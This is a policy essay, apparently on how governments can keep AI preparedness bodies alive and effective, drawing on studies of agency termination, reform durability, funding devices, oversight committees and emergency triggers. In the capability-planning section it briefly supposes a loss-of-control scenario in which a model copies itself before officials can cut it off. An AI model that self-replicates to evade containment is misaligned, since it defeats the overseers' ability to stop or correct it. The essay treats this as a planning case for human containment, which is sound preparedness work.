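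*The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) tracked 426 US federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997, excluding advisory and research bodies. By the end of 1997, 251 of them had ended. The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths* gives this share correctly as 59%, although Lewis's own article prints 62%. An agency counted as ended if the government abolished it with all its functions or reorganised it so thoroughly that it lost its identity. A new name alone did not count, so the American AI centre would not count as ended. Even when an agency ended, its work usually continued. When Congress closed the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, a new board in the Transportation Department took over its remaining duties.

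Lewis then estimated how circumstances changed an agency's risk of ending in any given year. Agencies created by statute were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action. The risk was about 67% higher when the president belonged to a different party from the president in office when the agency began. It more than tripled when one party controlled the whole government at the agency's founding and the other party later controlled all of it. Having a separate line in the budget, which Lewis used as a rough measure of size, made no reliable difference.

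Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, used nearly the same agencies to study which legal protections were associated with longer survival. The median agency had lasted ten years. The table gives the estimates as multiples of an agency's typical lifetime, holding the other features constant. The ranges are 95% intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

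| Feature | Share of agencies | Typical lifetime multiplied by | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Created by statute | 42% | 1.6 | 1.1 to 2.3 |
| Exempt from normal White House budget review | 9% | 4.1 | 1.5 to 11 |
| Members must come from more than one party | 5% | 3.2 | 1.1 to 9 |
| Leaders serve fixed terms | 14% | 1.5 | 0.8 to 2.9 |
| Pays its own way through sales | not given | 1.1 | 0.3 to 3.8 |

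The estimate for statutes is the most precise. The two larger effects are based on 39 and 23 agencies and could be much smaller than they look. The result for self-financing agencies is consistent with a large benefit, a large harm or no effect. Boards and commissions lasted about half as long as agencies with a single head, unless they had fixed terms and a balance between parties.

Some of the apparent protection may come from popularity, since an agency with powerful supporters is more likely to get a statute and would probably have lasted longer even without one. Lewis controlled for an agency's function and for the politics at its founding, but had no direct measure of support from the people the agency served. The law has also changed since 1997. In a series of decisions since 2020, the Supreme Court has narrowed Congress's power to stop presidents from dismissing agency heads, so fixed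 terms and party balance probably protect agencies less than they used to.

Programmes are harder to end than agencies. UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation* describes research by William Howell and Christopher Berry on all 2,059 federal programmes established between 1971 and 2003. According to a Niskanen Center interview, a programme had about a 1% chance of termination in each of its first ten years, and a 4% to 5% chance of either ending or changing substantially. About 15% ended within twenty years. The risk was highest in the first decade, so the American and British AI institutes, both founded in 2023, have most of their highest-risk years ahead of them.

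In Britain between 1989 and 2012, ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially when the media covered those agencies heavily. Agencies that missed their performance targets were no more likely to close than those that met them.

### Why reforms come apart after they pass

A law can also stop working while the agency that runs it stays open. Patashnik, in *Reforms at Risk*, followed reforms in six areas of American policy for years after Congress passed them. Kamarck, who ran President Clinton's programme to streamline government, reviewed the book in *Reinventing Reform* and summarised how the reforms fared. Airline deregulation and trading in permits for acid rain pollution lasted. Congress almost immediately repealed a 1988 expansion of Medicare, the health programme for older people. Reforms to government purchasing partly lasted. More than 15,000 changes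 to the tax code by 2005 gradually eroded the Tax Reform Act of 1986, and large farm subsidies returned six years after the law meant to reduce them.

Patashnik argues that reforms last when they break up the arrangements behind the old policy and give people a stake in the new one. Congress abolished the board that had protected airlines from competition, so no agency remained to bring the old rules back. The tax reform did nothing similar, and Congress continued to write tax bills under the same rules while lobbyists asked the same committees for new exemptions.

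Patashnik and Zelizer, in *The Struggle to Remake Politics*, add that a reform can start out too weak to win supporters. The Model Cities programme of the 1960s was meant to concentrate money on about a dozen struggling cities. By the time it passed, 227 congressional districts were eligible for the same total sum, so no city got enough to fight for the programme, and the government merged it into another one a few years later. Benefits that arrive late also make it harder to win supporters. A narrow vote is a risk too, because laws that pass over more opposition are more likely to be amended.

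These cases are discouraging for AI preparedness, which spreads small benefits across everyone and leaves its most powerful opponents in place. Governments can still create some supporters. Illinois will require auditors from 2028, and they will have a business to defend. Hospitals and banks might support a testing body that regularly warned them about flaws in their software. A developer that has already paid to comply with a rule may also want its rivals to keep paying. But Patashnik chose a handful of prominent reforms, so we can learn more from them about how a law unravels than about how often that happens.

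### Statutes and money set aside

Only another act can abolish a body created by statute, but the statute protects little beyond the body's legal existence. The American pandemic office kept its statute while losing nearly all its staff, and the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) still has its statute thirty years after Congress stopped funding it.

Setting money aside for several years means supporters have to win fewer votes, and opponents have to act to take the money away. But the reserved sum also attracts lawmakers who need money for something else. The 2010 health reform law created a Prevention and Public Health Fund worth $15 billion over its first decade and $2 billion a year after that. In February 2012 Congress took $6.25 billion out of it over nine years to help pay doctors who treat Medicare patients. Project BioShield's ten-year fund lost a similar share, but most of that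 went to related biodefence work. BioShield may have done better because its money had a narrower purpose, though it is hard to tell from two cases.

### Fees from the industry

An agency that charges the companies it regulates depends less on taxpayers. The best-known American example dates from 1992, when Congress let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charge drug companies for reviewing their products. The agency hired hundreds of reviewers, and by the end of the 1990s, reviews that had often taken more than two years took about one. Fees now pay for roughly two-thirds of the review work.

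The law included a useful safeguard that lets the FDA collect the fees only if Congress keeps the agency's ordinary funding above a set level, so legislators cannot simply replace public money with company money. The weakness is that the fee law expires every five years, and the agency negotiates its performance goals with the industry before each renewal. Critics think this has made the agency too keen on speed.

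Frontier AI developers could easily afford such fees. Six companies could cover the American centre's $10 million budget for less than $2 million each. But a body funded by six companies would be more vulnerable to pressure from any one of them than the FDA is, because the FDA charges hundreds of firms. The fee would have to be compulsory, and its size should not depend on the test results.

### Advisers whom ministers must answer

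Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 is meant to keep ministers' attention on a long-term problem when other issues compete for it. It created the Climate Change Committee, an independent body that recommends limits on the country's emissions for five-year periods. Parliament sets each limit about twelve years before the period begins. The committee reports to Parliament on progress by the end of June each year, and the government must publish a reply by 15 October.

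The Act has survived under six later prime ministers, and Britain met its first three limits, covering 2008 to 2022. A recession and the decline of coal made this easier, so the committee does not deserve all the credit. But the legal duties also had some force. The High Court ruled in 2022 and 2024 that the government's climate plans fell short of the Act's requirements, and ministers had to rewrite them.

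Ministers can also reply without doing much. In 2024 the committee judged that credible plans covered only about a third of the emissions cuts needed for the country's 2030 target, and it has complained for years about poor preparation for floods and heat. Governments can quietly weaken such a body. After the committee's chair left in 2023, it had only an interim chair for about two years. Parliament could even repeal the Act. Only a handful of MPs voted against it in 2008, but the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised in October 2025 to abolish it.

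A similar committee for AI could report each year on whether the state was able to detect and contain a dangerous model. Its job would be harder than that of the climate advisers, because readiness can't be measured the way emissions are, in tonnes. But a fixed date for the government's reply would bring the subject back to Parliament even in years without an incident. Select committees can already expect a reply from the British government, but only by convention, and each committee chooses whether to examine AI.

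### Offices for future generations

Israel's parliament, the Knesset, created a Commission for Future Generations in 2001 and appointed a retired judge, Shlomo Shoham, to run it. The commissioner could demand information from public bodies and comment on bills in about a dozen fields. The Knesset had to allow reasonable time for these comments, so the commissioner could delay a bill when its sponsors were in a hurry. When Shoham's five-year term ended in 2006, the Knesset did not replace him, and it abolished the post in 2010. Members complained about the office's cost and its interference in their work.

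Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016, under a 2015 act. The commissioner serves for seven years, advises public bodies and reviews their decisions. A body that receives a formal recommendation must publish a response and follow the advice unless it has a good reason not to. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed a new motorway near Newport that would have cost more than £1 billion, and the Welsh first minister cancelled it in 2019. The minister cited cost and environmental damage, so he might have cancelled it even without Howe's opposition.

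The Israeli office could delay the work of the people who decided whether it survived, and they abolished it. The Welsh office has lasted longer with weaker powers and a budget of roughly £1.5 million a year, which is too small to attract much attention or to check many decisions. Two offices in different political systems are not enough to show that weaker powers help an office survive, but an AI body that could delay popular products would likely face the same resentment.

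### Sunset clauses and the arithmetic of renewal

A sunset clause lets opponents end a law by doing nothing. This matters more when the law comes up for renewal more often. Suppose a programme has a 90% chance of winning each renewal vote, independent of the others. If it needs a vote every year, its chance of lasting ten years is 35%. If it needs a vote only every five years, the chance is 81%. The five-year schedule would lose its advantage only if the chance of winning each vote fell to about 59%.

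Real renewal votes are correlated, because the same people tend to vote for the same reasons each time. A programme that won easily last year will probably win again, while one with a determined enemy on a key committee may lose several times. In the invented example, suppose half of all programmes have a 99% chance of renewal at each vote and the other half have 81%. The average is still 90%, but 51% of the programmes would last through ten yearly votes. The actual record is better still. At the rate of outright termination given for American programmes, about 1% a year, roughly 90% would survive their first decade.

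American programmes can continue after their authorisation expires. The National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower spending, counted 457 expired programmes in *Zombie Programs and a $500 Billion Oversight Failure* and estimated that such programmes still received nearly half a trillion dollars in one year. The nanotechnology initiative and the main pandemic programmes also continued this way.

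Congress cannot as easily restore a legal power that has expired. From 2007, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards required dangerous chemical plants to protect themselves against theft and attack. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend the programme, but Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked a quick vote in the Senate and the law expired. Federal inspectors could no longer enforce security at about 3,200 sites or check workers' names against the terrorist watch list. More than two years later, Congress had still not restored the programme.

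The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protected companies from some lawsuits when they shared details of cyberattacks with each other and with the government. It expired on 30 September 2025, although a House committee had unanimously backed a renewal that month. Paul, who by then chaired the Senate committee responsible, had again opposed a simple extension. Congress revived the law in November as part of the bill that ended a government shutdown, but only until the end of January 2026. Paul contributed to both lapses, which illustrates why renewals are not independent.

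For AI, then, an expiry date on a spending authorisation is a fairly small danger, but one on the power to demand a developer's test results could be serious. A legislature that wants to revisit such a power can require a review by a set date and leave the power in force until it votes to change it.

### Getting useful work out of a body that survives

Deadlines are the most common way to make an agency act, and their record is mixed. A 1985 review by the Environmental Law Institute and another research group found that the Environmental Protection Agency had met only about 14% of the deadlines Congress had set for it. Congress had imposed hundreds of them, often without giving the agency enough staff to do the work. Deadlines can also make the work worse. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in 2008 that drugs the FDA approved just before its review deadlines were more likely to have serious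 safety problems later, though the FDA disputed their data. A testing body that had to clear every frontier model within 30 days might similarly approve some of them without enough scrutiny as the deadline approached.

Auditors have a better record of getting agencies to fix things. American agencies must tell Congress within 180 days what they will do about a recommendation from the Government Accountability Office, which then publishes whether they did it. They carry out roughly three-quarters of its recommendations within four years. No outside body checked whether British officials acted on the lessons from the Cygnus pandemic exercise, and they left most of that work unfinished. The comparison is rough, because auditors may favour recommendations that agencies can manage, and many of the Cygnus lessons were expensive to act on. But following up costs little, and agencies have a reason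 to finish the work if they know someone will ask about it again.

Exercises work better when somebody has to act on the results. In 2009 American regulators tested whether the 19 largest banks could survive a deeper recession, published the figures for each bank, and told ten of them to raise a total of about $75 billion. An exercise on AI could likewise end with a published list of failures, omitting details that would help an attacker, and a deadline for fixing each one.

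Britain already has a process that could be used to hold such exercises to account. In 2026 its National Capabilities Assessment examined all 23 of the government's emergency response capabilities, and for the first time a separate team looked for flaws in the conclusions. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the national risk register treats AI as a slow-moving problem rather than a possible emergency, so this assessment is currently the only route by which an AI emergency could enter the planning. No department is clearly responsible for working out what capabilities an AI emergency would require.

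### Planning by capability instead of by forecast

Governments usually rank risks by likelihood and damage and prepare for those at the top. Mengesha and colleagues object that nobody can give a credible likelihood for most AI emergencies, and that Britain's assessment excludes emerging risks more than two years away. They propose a five-step method that starts with what a government would need to be able to do.

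1. **Choose varied scenarios.** The team took four kinds of threat: loss of control, illegitimate concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. For each they picked three yes-or-no questions. For cyberattacks, the questions were whether someone intended the harm, whether few or many people had access to the system, and whether it acted without human approval. Three questions give eight combinations, and the team looked for a scenario to fit each one, preferring severe ones.
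2. **List capabilities.** One example is cutting off the machines a model runs on.
3. **Rate each capability in each scenario.** Raters first decide whether the scenario creates a need for it, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything else could take its place. They then score its effectiveness and its side effects from 1 to 3, writing down their reasons before the scores.
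4. **Apply a decision rule.** A cautious government might count the scenarios in which a capability helps without causing severe side effects. Another might count only those in which it changes the outcome of the crisis.
5. **Repeat the process** when agreed signs show that the threats have changed.

In the third step, a rater breaks the scenario into a series of moments and finds the earliest one at which a sensible government would both know that it should act and be able to reach the target. For example, cutting off a model before it has copied itself is effective, but officials may not know they should act until an hour later, when there may be forty copies.

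In the pilot, most ranking rules gave similar results, with mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries near the top. The exception was the rule that counts only decisive measures. Containing a deployed model was decisive in 32% of scenarios, more than any other measure, while mobilising institutions was decisive in 4%. Coordination helps in nearly every crisis, but it is rarely enough to end one. The capabilities needed only in the very worst scenarios were all forms of containment, so preparing for those scenarios requires only a few additional capabilities.

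Mengesha and colleagues hope that governments could therefore act before they agree on how much risk to accept, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Most of the rules they compared require a capability to be at least partly effective, so some agreement between the rankings is automatic. The method also gives every scenario equal weight, so the choice of scenarios largely replaces forecasts in determining the rankings. The pilot includes only a small part of the thousands of judgements needed for a full set of ratings. The step-by-step questions are still worth using now, even if a government ignores the pilot's numbers.

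### Agreeing in advance when to act

Capability planning of this kind covers what a government should be able to do but not when it should act. The RAND research report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) recommends contingency plans with explicit triggers, meaning observable events that force officials to reconsider. Its examples include an AI system finishing a software project of several weeks by itself and AI systems doing more than half of AI research. It also recommends matching each response to its own evidence, so that safety rules depend on what models can do and help for workers depends on actual job losses.

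With a trigger, officials decide what they will do before a particular company's product is at stake. If they later don't do it, they have to explain why. NASA's written procedure for asteroid warnings worked this way in 2025, so the agency did not have to debate whether to alert others.

American banking law shows how a trigger for government action can come too late. Since 1991 regulators have had to take stronger and stronger action as a bank's capital falls below set levels, and must normally close the bank if almost none is left. Congress wanted to stop regulators from delaying in the hope that banks would recover, as they had in the 1980s. But when hundreds of banks failed after 2008, government auditors found that the rule had not prevented large losses, because capital often falls only after a bank is in deep trouble. An AI trigger based on injuries or damage would also come too late.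 One based on test results would come earlier, but popular tests often become too easy for AI systems within two years.

Developers would be the first to know how much of their research AI was doing, but Sarma and colleagues expect them to be reluctant to share the figure. Companies can also rewrite their own triggers. Mengesha and colleagues note that in February 2026 Anthropic changed its safety policy so that any slowdown would depend on rivals taking measures Anthropic could verify. That may be reasonable for a company that fears losing ground to a less careful one, but it means governments cannot rely on such policies in place of their own.

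Once a trigger is met, officials need a draft law or order ready to put into effect, as Britain had with its draft pandemic flu bill. For AI, lawyers could draft an order requiring data centres to cut off a named model, with rules for appeals and compensation and a date on which the order would end. Drafting costs very little, but people outside government may not get to examine the draft until it is too late to change it. American presidents have kept secret drafts of emergency orders since the 1950s, and some early ones provided for censorship and detention without trial. A legislature can reduce this risk by publishing and debating a draft before an emergency.

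### Preserving the option to act

Two recent proposals would have governments build the ability to regulate AI without first deciding whether to regulate it. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock assume that the benefits of very advanced AI will probably exceed its risks, but that institutions take too long to build for governments to wait for certainty. They want governments to collect information from developers, protect whistleblowers, test models before release, share findings with allies and help companies protect their models from theft. They also want agencies to be able to update legal definitions without a new statute. They argue that the burden on companies would be negligible because taxpayers would bear most of the cost.

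Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, is more worried that governments will lose their options. A government might no longer be able to restrain AI if powerful chips spread widely, if better methods let people train dangerous models with fewer chips, or if a company releases such a model for anyone to download. There may be no way to tell when that point has passed, so Barnett favours acting well before it seems necessary.

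The case for building knowledge and staff early is strong because both take years. But Winter and Bullock go too far when they write that, if the stakes are this high, virtually anything that slightly improves the odds is worth its cost. That reasoning would justify almost any programme, including useless ones, and a government still has to choose which measures to fund first. People who oppose regulation also have good reason to think that an agency with inspectors, data and ready-made rules will eventually use them, so proposals like these may meet more resistance than their low cost would suggest.

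### When protection does harm

Measures that protect an effective agency protect an ineffective one just as well. Congress largely deregulated railways and trucking in 1980, after years of complaints that the Interstate Commerce Commission was keeping prices high, but took another fifteen years to close the commission. Similarly, the British agencies that survived were not the ones that performed best. This is a serious objection to protecting AI agencies, because AI tests go out of date quickly. It is a reason to protect an agency's existence and budget while leaving its methods and priorities open to regular outside review.

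Independence can also reduce a body's influence, as the American centre's small part in the decisions of 2026 suggests. The Climate Change Committee's legal right to an answer partly solves this problem, because independence does little harm if someone powerful has to read the body's findings.

The objection about democracy is more serious. Lewis saw durable agencies as a problem because a president elected on a promise to change policy finds more and more of the government beyond their control. It would be hard to defend letting officials block an AI model worth billions if no elected person could remove or overrule them. The sensible division is to insulate the people who measure the danger and leave the decision to politicians. A minister could then approve a model that the testers thought unsafe, but could not stop them from saying so.

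### The devices ranked by strength of evidence

| Rank | Device | Best evidence | What it mainly protects or improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Statutory footing | Over 400 agencies across fifty years; clear effect in both of Lewis's analyses | Survival |
| 2 | Exemption from White House budget review; party balance | The same agencies, but only 39 and 23 with these features | Survival |
| 3 | Audit follow-up | Decades of official records, without a comparison group | Capacity |
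| 4 | No automatic expiry for legal powers | Two well-documented lapses | Survival |
| 5 | Advisers with a right to a reply | One long-running case, backed by court rulings | Both |
| 6 | Multi-year funds | Two funds, both of which Congress raided | Survival |
| 7 | Industry fees | One strong case; no clear effect among self-financing agencies | Capacity |
| 8 | Dated duties | Many cases with conflicting results | Capacity |
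| 9 | Exercises with published results | A few cases; results depend on follow-up | Capacity |
| 10 | Agreed triggers and pre-drafted measures | A few cases outside AI | Capacity |
| 11 | Future-generations offices | Two offices, one of them abolished | Attention |
| 12 | Capability-based planning for AI | One small pilot | Capacity |

The devices are ordered by how much is known about each, not by how much good it would do. Researchers can look up when an agency closed, but they have no such record of whether it was useful, so the devices that help agencies survive rank higher. Some of the lower-ranked devices take little enough work to try anyway. In a few months, a few lawyers could draft an order for shutting down a model, whereas the effort to pass a statute for the American testing centre has taken years and has not yet succeeded.
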